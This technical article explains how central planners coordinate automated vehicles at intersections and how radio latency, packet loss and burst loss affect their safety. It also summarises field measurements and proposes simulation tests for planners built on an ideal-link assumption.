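# Central Coordination of Automated Vehicles over Imperfect Radio Links: Latency, Packet Loss and Safety

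## How a central planner directs automated vehicles, and what it assumes about the radio link

A central planner is one computer, at the roadside or on a network server, that sets the order, timing or speed of many automated vehicles. It receives each vehicle's position and intended route by radio and sends back instructions. The usual setting is a road intersection. A planner that controls a single intersection is called an intersection manager, and it could replace the traffic light once nearly all vehicles drive themselves.

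A second use is motorway merging, where the planner opens a gap in one stream of traffic and times a vehicle from the slip road to fill it. The geometry is simpler because every vehicle ends up in the same lane. *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (2025) treats on-ramps, roundabouts and intersections as cases of one problem, with the intersection as the most complex.

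The radio technology is V2X (vehicle-to-everything), which covers communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment, networks or people. One of the two kinds of V2X radio descends from Wi-Fi, is called ITS-G5 in Europe and DSRC in the United States, and sends messages directly between radios. The other builds on mobile-phone standards and can send messages directly or through a base station. Both let a vehicle routinely broadcast its position and speed. Standards for negotiating a manoeuvre are less mature. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) reports that the European standards body ETSI is still working on the Maneuver Coordination Message, which would carry such negotiations.

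Radio messages take time to arrive, and some are lost. Many published planners leave both delay and loss out of their models. How much this omission matters depends on what the messages are for.

### One car's way through the intersection

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, described a scheme that many later studies build on or use as a benchmark. A car requests a reservation in advance, which they compared to booking a hotel room. The reservation permits one vehicle to use a stretch of road during a stated time window.

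The car's software estimates when the car will reach the intersection and at what speed, then sends the manager a request. The request has fifteen fields, including the arrival time, speed and lane, the intended turn, and the car's dimensions and acceleration limits. It does not include the car's current position, so the manager calculates any distance it needs by multiplying the arrival speed in the request by the time remaining.

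To check for conflicts, the manager then divides the intersection into a grid of *n* × *n* tiles and simulates the car's path in time steps, noting which tiles the car would cover and when. If another vehicle has already reserved any of those tiles for the same time, the attempt fails. The manager tries at most two versions of the crossing. In the first, the car accelerates to its top speed as soon as it enters; in the second, it holds a constant speed. The manager does not try the second version for cars that would arrive slower than about 10 m/s, because they would occupy the tiles for too long.

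If either version works, the manager books the tiles and sends a confirmation with the arrival time, how early or late the car may be, the lane and speed, and a list of accelerations to follow inside the intersection. If neither works, the manager sends a rejection. No car enters without a confirmation, so a rejected car slows down and may ask again after half a second or half the time left until its arrival, whichever is shorter. A car that finds it cannot arrive as booked cancels its reservation, and one that is running early can ask for a better slot.

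The manager handles requests first come, first served. It decides each one as it arrives and does not cancel a reservation to make room for a later request. In simulation, a naive version of this rule let cars further back in a queue keep booking tiles that the car at the front needed. Dresner and Stone fixed this by having the manager, after refusing a car, also refuse the cars behind it in the lane until that car has a reservation.

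The manager also adds a safety buffer of extra distance or time around each vehicle to cover uncertainty. The buffer combines a small fixed margin with a time margin, so it lengthens along the direction of travel as speed rises. Dresner and Stone designed these margins for noisy sensors and imprecise steering and braking. They used a longer time margin, such as one second, on the exit tiles to give vehicles a normal following distance as they leave.

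### Other ways to choose the order

*Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), a survey, found that most research on the subject uses first come, first served. It also found rules that favour the longest queue or certain types of vehicle. In *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2012), Vasirani and Ossowski kept the reservation scheme but auctioned the slots, so that space goes to the drivers who value it most.

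Serving vehicles in order of arrival can waste road space. Suppose three cars arrive from the north, east and south, in that order, all going straight on. Strict arrival order needs three crossings, but letting the north and south cars go together needs only two. *Conflict-free Cooperation Method for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a graph problem. Each vehicle is a point, and a line joins any two that can cross at the same time. The planner looks for the smallest number of groups in which every pair is joined, and sends the groups through one after another. The aim is to minimise the evacuation time, which is when the last vehicle reaches the stop line. The number of possible orders grows very quickly as vehicles are added, so the paper uses an approximate method for heavy traffic.

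The planner in that design sets the order, and each vehicle controls its own speed to follow it. Other planners also compute the trajectories. *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (2025) places the intersection manager on a server at the edge of the network. The manager collects the vehicles' states and computes their control instructions jointly.

A third family of planners learns its decisions from data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, trained a controller for a roadside unit, first on recordings of real traffic and then in a driving simulator. The unit scans the intersection with lasers, works out throttle, brake and steering for each automated car, and sends these commands over the link. When controlling up to three cars, it failed in fewer than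 0.03% of simulated runs.

Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (2026), in *LIDSA*, used a large language model to make this decision instead. The model reads a short description of the leading vehicle on each approach, including its intended turn and priority, and decides which approach goes and which yields. Ordinary software turns that decision into a recommended speed for every vehicle and updates these speeds each second.

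These designs lean on the radio link to very different degrees.

| Kind of planner | What the vehicle reports | What comes back | When the vehicle needs a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | A promised arrival time and speed | A time window and a list of accelerations | Once, if nothing changes |
| Optimised order | Position and speed | A place in the crossing order | Whenever new arrivals change the order |
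| Language model with speed advice | Intended turn, priority and preferences | A recommended speed | About once a second |
| Learned direct control | Its state, in a continuous exchange | Throttle, brake and steering | At every control step |

When radio messages stop, a car with a reservation can still follow it, but a car steered by radio has no instructions unless its designers have given it a fallback that it can carry out by itself.

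### What they promise over traffic lights

A traffic light stops whole streams of vehicles, including those with a clear path, whereas a planner that schedules vehicles individually can fit them between each other. In Dresner and Stone's first simulations, with one lane in each direction, traffic lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds were all over capacity at the highest traffic level. At the same level, a reservation scheme that divided the intersection into only four tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey. In a fuller simulation with three lanes each way, the average delay reached about 0.35 seconds. It was never more than a second above the delay at an idealised intersection where vehicles passed straight through each other.

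Reservations performed less well in more recent simulations. Lakas and colleagues simulated a crossroads with a single lane on each approach. At 63% of the intersection's calculated capacity, the average delay per vehicle was 204 seconds under fixed signals, 87 seconds under a reservation scheme and 22 seconds under their own planner. At 94% of capacity, the delays were 360, 287 and 262 seconds, so most of the advantage had gone. The signal result at 63% looks odd, because a light at that load should not ordinarily keep drivers waiting for more than three minutes. Turning vehicles may have been blocking the only lane. The comparison probably overstates the gain over a well-designed signal, but it suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the layout and the traffic, and that it is not safe to plan around the near-zero delays of 2008.

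The gains come from small gaps between vehicles. Dresner and Stone wrote of "close calls" inside the intersection, where their cars ignore what their own sensors report about crossing traffic because a well-planned near miss looks just like a coming collision. The cars rely instead on the plan, whose quality is limited by the information used to make it.

### Latency, loss and information age

In a round trip, the vehicle sends a message to the planner over the uplink, the planner computes a decision, and the planner sends its answer back over the downlink. Each step takes time. Latency is the time between when a message is sent and when the receiver uses it. A round-trip figure means little unless the reader knows whether it includes computing time.

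Computing time can be the smallest part of the loop or by far the largest. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later roadside system took about 42 milliseconds to reach a decision in trials, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.6 metres. The language model in *LIDSA* took about 1.6 seconds on average, during which the same car travels 22 metres. To allow for this delay, Lakas and colleagues have the system request a decision when a car is 400 metres away and enforce it only from 200 metres, which leaves about 14 seconds at that speed. The system also stores past decisions for reuse when the same situation recurs. These measures compensate for slow right-of-way decisions, but not for a speed recommendation that reaches the car late.

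Packet loss occurs when a message never arrives, and it is usually given as a share of the messages sent. If a request is lost on the uplink, the planner has no record of the vehicle's request to cross. If an instruction is lost on the downlink, the planner continues as though the vehicle had received it, and the two then have different plans.

A percentage also hides how the losses fall. Burst loss means several consecutive losses with a common cause, such as a building in the way or an overloaded channel. What it does to the planner shows up in the information age, which is the time since the newest data the receiver holds was measured. Suppose a vehicle measures and sends its position every *T* seconds, and each message takes *L* seconds to arrive. If *k* messages in a row go missing, the age climbs to

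(*k* + 1)*T* + *L*

just before the next one lands. Take ten messages a second and a latency of 20 milliseconds, purely as an illustration. With no losses the age peaks at 120 milliseconds. A single loss raises the peak to 220 milliseconds, and three in a row raise it to 420, in which time a car at 50 km/h covers 5.8 metres. Three isolated losses in a hundred messages and three consecutive ones are both 3% packet loss, but the second case leaves the planner nearly twice as far behind. For the same reason a link can have a low average latency and still leave the planner with old data.

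### The ideal-link assumption

The ideal-link assumption is that messages arrive without delay, loss or error. Papers often state it explicitly. In the study of crossing order, Chen and colleagues list an "ideal communication condition without communication delay or packet loss" as their second assumption. *Cooperation Method of Connected and Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), a companion study of vehicles that change lanes before the junction, lists as its first assumption wireless communication "where communication delay and packet loss do not occur".

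The same study adds that it does so "as in most studies in this field", which is the impression of researchers who rely on the assumption themselves. Four years later, *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* similarly remarks that most existing methods coordinate vehicles using position points alone, without allowing for uncertainty in them. Neither remark gives a figure for how common the assumption is.

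*Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty* and *Safe and Efficient Coexistence of Autonomous Vehicles with Human-Driven Traffic* (2025) both still state as a numbered assumption that communication noise and delay between vehicles and traffic lights are negligible. Neither describes a central planner in the strict sense. In the first, the coordinator is only a database and the vehicles plan for themselves; in the second, automated vehicles exchange information with adaptive traffic lights. Recent papers on central planners tend to leave the assumption unstated. Lakas and colleagues, for example, list the simulator's time step, the road layout, the speed limits and the language model's settings, but no radio latency or packet loss.

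Other recent work no longer assumes a perfect radio link. The *Mini-Cars* experiment runs one-tenth-scale vehicles and a central controller over real ITS-G5 radio, and *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) tests a learned scheme with delayed and missing messages.

Early work already allowed for an imperfect link. Dresner and Stone required that a dropped message could delay a car but never cause a collision. Under their protocol, a car has no reservation until it receives a confirmation, so if the request or the confirmation is lost, the car slows down and sends another request. At worst, the manager holds some tiles that no car uses. A late confirmation should also be fairly harmless, because it gives the arrival time as an absolute clock time, and a car that can no longer meet that time cancels. The exception is the emergency stop that the manager broadcasts when a vehicle breaks down inside the intersection,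 because cars that miss this message keep following reservations that are no longer safe.

Researchers still have good reasons to assume an ideal link. Finding a good crossing order is already hard, and adding random delays to the model makes it impossible to tell whether a poor result comes from the order or the radio. Chen and colleagues give this sort of reason when they say that their assumptions "facilitate the design of the strategy". The assumption also gives an upper limit on performance. A planner with perfect information could always imitate one with poor information by delaying or discarding messages, so the best result with a perfect link cannot be worse than the best result with a bad one. If a scheme barely beats traffic lights under ideal conditions, there is no need to test it under real ones. Strictly, the limit holds only for the best possible planner. Simulating a first-come-first-served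 rule or a trained controller shows how that one design performed but does not establish an upper limit.

The third defence, that the assumption is easy to drop later, is weaker for lost instructions than for noise, which is the mildest of the link's problems. Both of the 2025 papers with the numbered assumption make this defence and cite earlier work that introduced communication noise. A somewhat larger safety buffer covers the modest error in a noisy position, but a fixed buffer does not cover a vehicle that misses an instruction and follows a different plan from the others. Right after assuming an ideal link, the lane-changing study by Chen and colleagues cites road tests in which average packet loss exceeded 20% for fast vehicles more than 500 metres apart, and notes that earlier studies usually set zones of 400 to 1,000 metres. It splits the work between two coordinators for that reason,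 but keeps the assumption.

A proof that vehicles cannot collide under an ideal link assumes that the planner knows where every vehicle is now and that every vehicle has the current plan. On a real link, each assumption is sometimes false, and the proof then no longer applies. The same is true of a proof of liveness, the property that every vehicle eventually gets through. Even if the planner's crossing order is correct, two cars can end up in deadlock, waiting for each other forever, if each needs a message that the other's reply was meant to trigger.

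The promised time savings are equally vulnerable to a poor link. Dresner and Stone considered putting the one-second exit margin on every tile, but rejected it because it would have destroyed the close interleaving that makes the scheme efficient. If late messages force a designer to add margins that large, the scheme may lose much of its advantage over a traffic light. The ranking of planners could also change. An optimised order makes many vehicles' plans depend on one another, so one stale position can spoil the plan for a whole group. First come, first served might lose less because it relies less on the link.

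## Measuring and modelling the delay and loss of a real link

A designer who stops assuming an ideal link needs to know how late messages arrive, how many are lost, and whether losses come singly or in runs. These depend on the type of radio, the site and the traffic. Equipment that delivers nearly every message on an empty street may lose many at a busy crossroads.

### How each type of radio delays and loses messages

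IEEE 802.11p is the Wi-Fi standard behind ITS-G5 and DSRC. All vehicles share one channel, and each radio listens before it sends. If the channel is busy, the radio waits for it to clear and then counts down a random number of short intervals. The waiting adds delay, and two radios that finish counting at the same time transmit over each other. Listening also fails when a building blocks the signal between two cars on different streets. Both may then transmit at once, and a roadside unit at the corner may decode neither message. Receivers do not acknowledge position broadcasts, so the sender cannot detect the loss. Dolati (2025) describes the result as low latency but congestion in dense traffic, in *Using SUMO to Simulate V2V Control Algorithms*.

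Direct cellular V2X, also called the sidelink, divides time and frequency into slots. In the mode that needs no base station, each car listens to find out which slots its neighbours have reserved, picks an unreserved one at random, and keeps it for several messages. Two cars that choose at the same moment can pick the same slot, though a receiver can often still decode the stronger signal. A car also cannot receive while it is transmitting, so it misses anything its neighbours send during that time.

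A baseline formula in *Analytical Model of NR-V2X Mode 2 with Re-Evaluation Mechanism* (2025) relates collisions to traffic. If cars always choose afresh when a reservation ends, the probability of a collision is

1 − (1 − 1/(*RC*))^(*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of cars, *C* the number of free slots to choose from and *R* the average number of messages per reservation. With *R* = 10 and *C* = 124, the probability is 1.5% for 20 cars and 4.6% for 60. But more cars also reserve more slots. If only 40 slots remain free, the figure for 60 cars rises to 13.7%.

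These collisions tend to repeat because two cars that share a slot keep colliding until the shorter of their reservations ends, as *Improving One-Shot Transmission in NR Sidelink Resource Allocation for V2X Communication* (2023) explains. If both reservations start together and last between 5 and 15 messages, the shorter one averages about eight messages, or 0.8 seconds at ten messages a second. Under the SAE J3161/1 standard, cars occasionally send a message in a different slot to break the pattern. The 2023 paper's refinement of this method shortened the worst gap between received messages by about a further 500 milliseconds, so the worst gaps under the standard must have been longer than that.

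Researchers have not settled how many messages the sidelink loses in dense traffic. Bello, Mukwaya and colleagues (2026), in *NS3Learn*, simulated an intersection with traffic lights where each connected car sent ten 256-byte messages a second. In the simulation, 95% of messages got through when two or three transmitters were within 300 metres, but only 19% did when there were about 60. With the same radio settings, an analytical model they assembled from two published models gave 84% for the crowded case.

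Bello and colleagues leave part of this disagreement unexplained. At the highest densities, their simulator recorded an average of seven transmissions competing for five places in each time interval. Sixty cars sending ten messages a second, with each message sent 2.5 times on average, would fill only about two of those places. The 19% is therefore better treated as a pessimistic case than as a forecast. Checking it on the road would take about sixty transmitting cars within 300 metres of each other.

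The remaining route runs through a mobile network. A car's message waits for airtime and then crosses the operator's network to a server, and the answer returns the same way. Delay grows with the queues along the route and the distance to the server. A moving car must also switch between base stations (handover), and its data may wait during the switch. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, streamed camera and laser-scanner data over 5G in Minneapolis. The delay per frame rose by about 48% when the radio channel went from good to poor, and by up to 85% when the phone in the car switched back and forth between base stations on a loop with turns. Short position messages load the network far less than video, so these percentages may not apply to a central planner, but its vehicles would still go through handovers.

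A jammer, which deliberately fills the channel with noise, can block any of these links.

### Buildings, distance and traffic

Short-range V2X radios work at about 5.9 GHz, where signals bend poorly around corners. For *Channel Measurements and Modeling based on Composite Environmental Factor*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) drove two cars at about 30 km/h through three built-up intersections in Changsha, China, and measured signal strength at 5.8 GHz. At such intersections, two cars can gain or lose line of sight to each other within a few tens of metres.

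The surroundings affected the received power even on clear streets. In open space, doubling the distance cuts the power to a quarter. In the model fitted to the Changsha data, doubling the distance cuts it to about a seventh at the most open intersection and a twentieth at the narrowest. The standard model from 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-phone standards, underestimated the loss on clear streets. Including the height and density of the buildings reduced the error there by about 8 decibels, a factor of six in power.

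A simulator with a generic radio model can therefore be badly wrong about a particular street corner. *VaN3Twin* (2025) reports a test in Turin in which a parked car transmitted to a car that started out of sight on a perpendicular street. A common simulator's results differed from the measured reception by 27.9%, while those from one that traced the signal's reflections differed by 8.2%. The unmodified radio model that Bello and colleagues used for comparison delivered every message within range, regardless of how many cars were transmitting.

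A central planner has an advantage because its antenna can stand at the corner with a line of sight down every approach, while cars on crossing streets have no line of sight to each other until late. Tall vehicles can still block the signal, and a bend or a side street can hide a car from the antenna.

Delay and loss get worse at rush hour, when more cars transmit and fewer slots are free. The planner also has the most conflicts to resolve then. Longer messages add to the load. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026) reports that signatures designed to resist quantum computers take up far more of the channel than current ones, so a link that can carry today's load may be overloaded after a security upgrade.

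### What road tests have found

Chen and colleagues' lane-changing study cites 20% packet loss beyond 500 metres. The figure comes from field experiments that Xu, Li and colleagues published in 2017 as *DSRC versus 4G-LTE for Connected Vehicle Applications*. It describes DSRC radios at 120 km/h, where the average round trip also exceeded 25 milliseconds. A car at that speed moves only 0.8 metres in 25 milliseconds, so the loss is more serious than the delay. Neither figure is a reliable guide to a city intersection, where cars are slower but buildings can cut the range well below 500 metres.

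In *Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications*, Savarese, Cauchi and colleagues (2026) mounted three 802.11p roadside units on one pole in Modena, Italy, and drove a car within about 500 metres of it. Their own unit with a built-in antenna received reliably to about 175 metres, and the same design with external antennas to about 300. Reception was worse in side streets. The surroundings also caused satellite positioning errors of several metres, so a message could arrive on time but contain the wrong position.

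*VALISENS* (2025) reports a maximum range of more than a kilometre in Dresden, with a clear line of sight and a very light load of about 2,700 messages in three hours. *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in Michigan in which a moving car sent messages of 51 to 1,231 bytes to a parked one ten times a second. The delivery rate fell with distance, fell faster for longer messages, and was lower on an urban highway than on a rural one.

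The most detailed 5G data come from *CICV5G* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which recorded more than 300,000 round trips between vehicle and cloud at a Tongji University test site in China. Vehicle speed had almost no effect on delay between 0 and 80 km/h. Sending 100 messages a second instead of 10 to 33 raised the average delay from about 19 to 28 milliseconds. Signal strength had the largest effect, with long delays up to 180 times as common where the signal was weak. In the rural zone, where the site's private network had poor coverage, 22% of round trips took over 100 milliseconds even for a parked car, and the connection dropped at 10 km/h. The average delay on the public network there was about 17 milliseconds.

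The following table compares the delays, with a further 5G test in Luxembourg City from *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025).

| Place and source | Link | Conditions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modena, Savarese and colleagues | 802.11p | Car parked near the pole | 1–4 ms on average |
| Dresden, *VALISENS* | V2X radio | Light load | 3 ms on average, 5 ms at most, one way |
| Tongji test site, Zhang and colleagues | 5G | 0–80 km/h, good coverage | 17–21 ms on average, 694 ms at most, round trip |
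| Minneapolis, Fezeu and colleagues | 5G | Nearby cloud server | 37 ms on average, round trip |
| Luxembourg City, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* | 5G | Short network test | 28 ms, round trip |

Each of these figures covers only part of the delay between a measurement and a vehicle's response. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a median delay of 498 milliseconds for an entire remote-driving loop over 5G, including the camera, screen and steering, with the vehicle standing still. An intersection manager needs no video screen, but its vehicles' sensors, software and brakes also add delay.

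### Latency and reliability targets

According to *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*, SAE J2945/1 requires a car's basic safety message, the American form of the position broadcast, to arrive within 100 milliseconds. For remote driving, Fezeu and colleagues cite requirements from 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies, that allow 100 milliseconds for sensor data sent from the car and 20 milliseconds for commands sent to it.

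*Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) notes that 3GPP has measured reliability by the greatest distance at which more than 95% of messages arrive. At ten messages a second, a 95% delivery rate means losing one message every two seconds on average.

These targets are for position broadcasts and remote driving, so the designer of a planner has to choose the closest match. A manager that sends throttle and brake commands resembles a remote driver, so the 20-millisecond limit applies. A reservation made well in advance can tolerate much more delay. The short-range averages in the table are well within every limit. If the Minneapolis round trip were split equally, each direction would take about 18 of the 20 milliseconds allowed, although downlink commands there travelled faster than uplink data.

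### Why an average is not enough

At the Tongji site, between 0.11% and 1.27% of round trips took 100 milliseconds or more, even in the well-covered zones. At ten messages a second, that means one late reply every 91 seconds at best and every 8 seconds at worst. In a separate run at 30 km/h, the signal dropped suddenly and the delay reached 480 milliseconds. The cloud's record of the car's position was then off by 4 metres.

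A fitted distribution can leave out abnormally long delays. Zhang and colleagues cleaned their data before comparing four standard distributions, and found that a gamma distribution fitted best. For ordinary delays, they measured a mean of about 18.7 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 2.9 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond delay is practically impossible under a gamma distribution with those values, so a simulation that draws from it will not test the planner on the delays most likely to cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues also compiled a separate set of abnormally long delays, which a designer should replay too.

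Averages also hide bursts of loss. 5GAA's method calculates the delivery rate over five seconds, or 50 messages at ten per second, so a half-second gap can still give a delivery rate of 90%. The Modena loss maps average over 100 received messages at a time, which takes at least ten seconds.

The simplest model treats every loss as independent, like a coin toss. If each message fails with probability *p*, a run of at least *k* losses starts when one message arrives and the next *k* fail. The probability of this at any given message is

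(1 − *p*) *p*^*k*

With 10% loss and *k* = 3, the result is 0.0009, or once in 1,111 messages. At ten messages a second, such a run starts about once every 111 seconds on each link. With thirty cars at the intersection, one starts on some link about every four seconds.

A two-state model, usually called the Gilbert model, adds bursts. In its simplest form the link is either good, when every message arrives, or bad, when none does. From one message to the next, a good link turns bad with probability *a* and a bad link recovers with probability *b*. The long-run loss is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and the average burst lasts 1/*b* messages. A run of at least *k* losses now starts with probability

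*ab*(1 − *b*)^(*k* − 1) / (*a* + *b*)

at each message. Setting *a* = *p* and *b* = 1 − *p* gives independent loss again.

In the next table, the loss stays at 10% and the rate at ten messages a second, and only the length of the loss bursts changes. An average burst of eight messages lasts roughly as long as two cars' sidelink messages keep colliding in the earlier example. The simulated cars in *NS3Learn* switch to more cautious driving after five losses in a row.

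| Average burst | 3 or more losses | 5 or more losses | 10 or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 messages (independent) | Every 111 s | Every 3.1 hours | Every 35 years |
| 3 messages | Every 6.8 s | Every 15 s | Every 115 s |
| 8 messages | Every 10 s | Every 14 s | Every 27 s |

A designer could reasonably ignore a full second of silence if losses were independent, but it happens about every two minutes on each link when bursts average three messages. Runs of three are slightly rarer in the last row than in the middle one because the same number of losses falls into fewer, longer bursts.

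The burst lengths in the table are illustrative. A designer should take the real values from a log of received messages, where the average number of messages lost per burst gives 1/*b* and the average number received between bursts gives 1/*a*.

Even a fitted two-state model leaves out two effects that matter at an intersection. First, losses depend on where a car is. A car at 50 km/h crosses a 30-metre radio shadow in about two seconds, but a car queuing there may stay out of contact until the queue moves. Second, an overloaded channel affects many cars at once, so modelling each link separately would make simultaneous failures look very rare. Replaying recorded losses from all the cars together, with their positions, preserves both effects.

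The choice of link model can change the conclusion about a design. Wang and colleagues simulated a car joining a main road using messages that described another car's next ten seconds of driving. The benefit barely changed until fewer than 40% of messages arrived. However, they assumed that losses were independent, so even at 40% delivery the chance of missing ten messages in a row was only about 0.6%. On a real road, a building beside the slip road could block ten in a row every time a car joins.

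Short tests can mislead in the same way. The Luxembourg test lost none of 85,068 packets. If losses were independent, the true loss rate could still be as high as about one in 28,000, at 95% confidence. If losses come in bursts, a short test may have missed the bad periods.

### What a link specification should contain

A specification should give the following figures separately for the uplink and the downlink, for each approach to the intersection, and at the heaviest expected traffic:

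- The test conditions: antenna positions, vehicle speeds, message size and rate, and the number of transmitters in range.
- The channel busy ratio, which is the share of the channel in use. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* measures it over 100 milliseconds.
- Latency as a median, a 99th and a 99.9th percentile and a maximum, with the points where timing starts and stops and whether it includes computing.
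- The share of messages delivered at each distance, and the distance at which it falls below 95%.
- The distribution of gaps between received messages, including the longest. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) defines the inter-packet gap as an average, which is not enough for this purpose.
- The average length of a burst and the average time between bursts.
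- The probability that nothing arrives during the longest silence the planner can tolerate.
- How often several vehicles lose contact at the same time.
- For a mobile network, how often handovers and disconnections occur and how long reconnection takes.
- The number of messages behind each figure, so that a reader can tell whether the test was long enough to catch rare failures.

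## Testing a planner built for a perfect link

After measuring the link, a designer still has to find out how the planner behaves on it. A half-second delay may be harmless in one kind of message and cause a crash in another, so it helps to follow each kind separately.

### What follows from each late or lost message

When a position report arrives late, the planner places the car behind its true position and may send another car across in front of it, through a gap that is smaller than calculated. Planners can reduce the error by projecting each car forward using its last known speed. *Motion Estimation of Connected and Automated Vehicles under Communication Delay* (2021) describes a simulated first-come-first-served crossing with varying delay and periodic packet loss. The estimated position stayed within 0.2 metres of the true one when the software updated its prediction 100 times a second.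 Projection works less well when a car brakes hard just after sending its report, which is when an accurate position is most important.

The planner can recognise an old report by its timestamp and respond by leaving more room, which lengthens queues. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing the safety warnings in connected cars, distinguishes old information from information that looks current but is wrong, and from information that was never sent. The planner has no basis for leaving more room when a report looks current but gives the wrong position, or when a car is missing from its data.

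The effect of a lost request depends on what a car does when it gets no reply. Under Dresner and Stone's protocol, the car slows down and resends the request, so the usual result is a queue. If cars carry on unless they receive an instruction to yield, the planner may give the same space to another car. Wu and colleagues simulated a similar situation without a central planner, in which two cars on crossing roads would reach the junction together. When both transmitted, the later one yielded in all ten runs and their closest approach was 12.7 metres. When only one transmitted, the closest approach was 5.6 metres and the cars touched in two of the ten runs. The results were the same when neither transmitted.

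A vehicle that acts on a late command does the right thing in the wrong place. If the command changes its speed by Δ*v* and takes effect *d* seconds late, the car ends up

Δ*v* × *d*

away from its planned position, and stays there until another command corrects it. A car that speeds up from 36 to 50 km/h half a second late falls about 2 metres behind. One that brakes to a stop from 50 km/h half a second late stops 6.9 metres too far on, possibly in the path of crossing traffic. A late start can be dangerous too, because a car that enters the intersection late also leaves it late.

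A command that specifies a clock time for the action avoids this error if it arrives before that time. Skysong Innovations, a university technology-transfer organisation, reports that in tests with one-tenth-scale cars, such a method had 1.62 times the throughput of one with extra safety buffers. Skysong is marketing the invention, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

If a command never arrives, the vehicle either continues with its old plan or stops. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025), which models lines of vehicles driving close together, assumes that a vehicle keeps the last acceleration value it received. If the vehicle ahead brakes and the new value does not arrive in time, the two vehicles may collide.

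Wu and colleagues simulated a similar failure with a line of three cars, in which the second car hid the first from the third. When the first car braked hard and the second relayed its warning, the third began braking 1.49 seconds after the first, and there were no collisions in ten runs. Without the relay, the third car began braking 3.52 seconds after the first, once it had visual evidence, and seven of the ten runs ended in a collision. A vehicle that stops when commands cease stays clear of crossing traffic only if it has room to stop before the intersection, and the vehicle behind may not be prepared for the stop.

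As a rule, losing a message that lets a vehicle go causes delay, while losing one that makes it slow down or stop can cause a collision. Lost permissions can also block the intersection permanently. Suppose the planner puts car A first and car B second, but A never receives the message to go. A waits for permission, B waits for A to clear, and the planner waits for A to report that it has left. They stay deadlocked unless one of them repeats a message or stops waiting. Zheng, Lin and colleagues, who designed a protocol to tolerate delay, warned in 2017 that network congestion or an attack could make earlier designs unsafe or deadlock them in this way.

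### How to run the test

The test needs a traffic simulator and a radio simulator that run together. In each time step, the traffic simulator moves the vehicles and passes their positions to the radio simulator, which calculates which messages arrive and when. The planner receives only those messages. Its commands go back through the radio simulator, and the vehicles act on the commands that reach them.

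*Parallel Closed-Loop Connected Vehicle Simulator for Large-Scale Transportation Network Management* (2018) explains that the two programs have to exchange results continuously because each affects the other. If lost messages cause a queue, more cars transmit near the intersection and the channel gets busier, so more messages may be lost. Replaying recorded losses gives realistic bursts but leaves out this feedback.

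In a full radio simulation, delay and loss tend to rise together, so a designer cannot tell which one caused a bad result. The designer should therefore first set each by hand, with the other at zero, and then use the radio simulator. The table gives one possible plan, with values in the range that road tests and the earlier burst calculations suggest. Every row needs one run in low traffic and one in high traffic.

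| Test | Added delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect link | None | None |
| Delay alone | 10, 50, 100, 250 and 500 ms | None |
| Scattered loss | None | 1%, 10% and 30% of messages |
| Burst loss | None | The same shares, in bursts averaging 3 and 8 messages |
| Silence | None | All messages to and from one car for 1, 2 and 3 s |
| One bad approach | 100 ms on one road | 10% on the same road |
| Radio simulator | Whatever the model produces | Whatever the model produces |

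The silence test follows *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019), which cut one vehicle's communication at 51, 31 and 11 metres from the intersection. These points were well before the vehicle would request to cross, just before the request, and just before it entered. For each of the nine combinations of distance and silence duration, the study also varied the other vehicle's starting position, because a silence does no harm when no other vehicle is crossing.

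*The Effects of Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Communication Reliability on Performance of Signalized Intersection Traffic* (2021) provides a precedent for testing a poor link on a single approach. It combined the traffic simulator Vissim with the radio simulator OMNeT++ to test a traffic-light controller that uses messages from vehicles. Vehicle delays were largely the same whether the poor link affected one approach or all of them.

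The simulator's settings can hide failures. Several of these studies use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator with three default behaviours that affect the results. Cars give way to one another at junctions, so their braking may hide a planner's mistake. SUMO also does not check for collisions between cars inside a junction. When a car has waited for five minutes, SUMO moves it further along its route, which clears a deadlock that would be permanent on a real road. A tester has to change all three settings before a result of "no collisions, no deadlock" means much.

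The test should record at least four measures:

- Collisions, as a share of the vehicles that cross, so that runs with different traffic levels are comparable.
- Near misses, as the smallest gap between vehicles and the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and the next one entering it. In the two-car experiment by Wu and colleagues, this time was 2.04 seconds when both cars transmitted and 0.28 seconds otherwise.
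- Throughput, as the number of vehicles per hour that leave the intersection.
- Waiting time, as an average and a maximum, together with the number of vehicles still waiting when the run ends.

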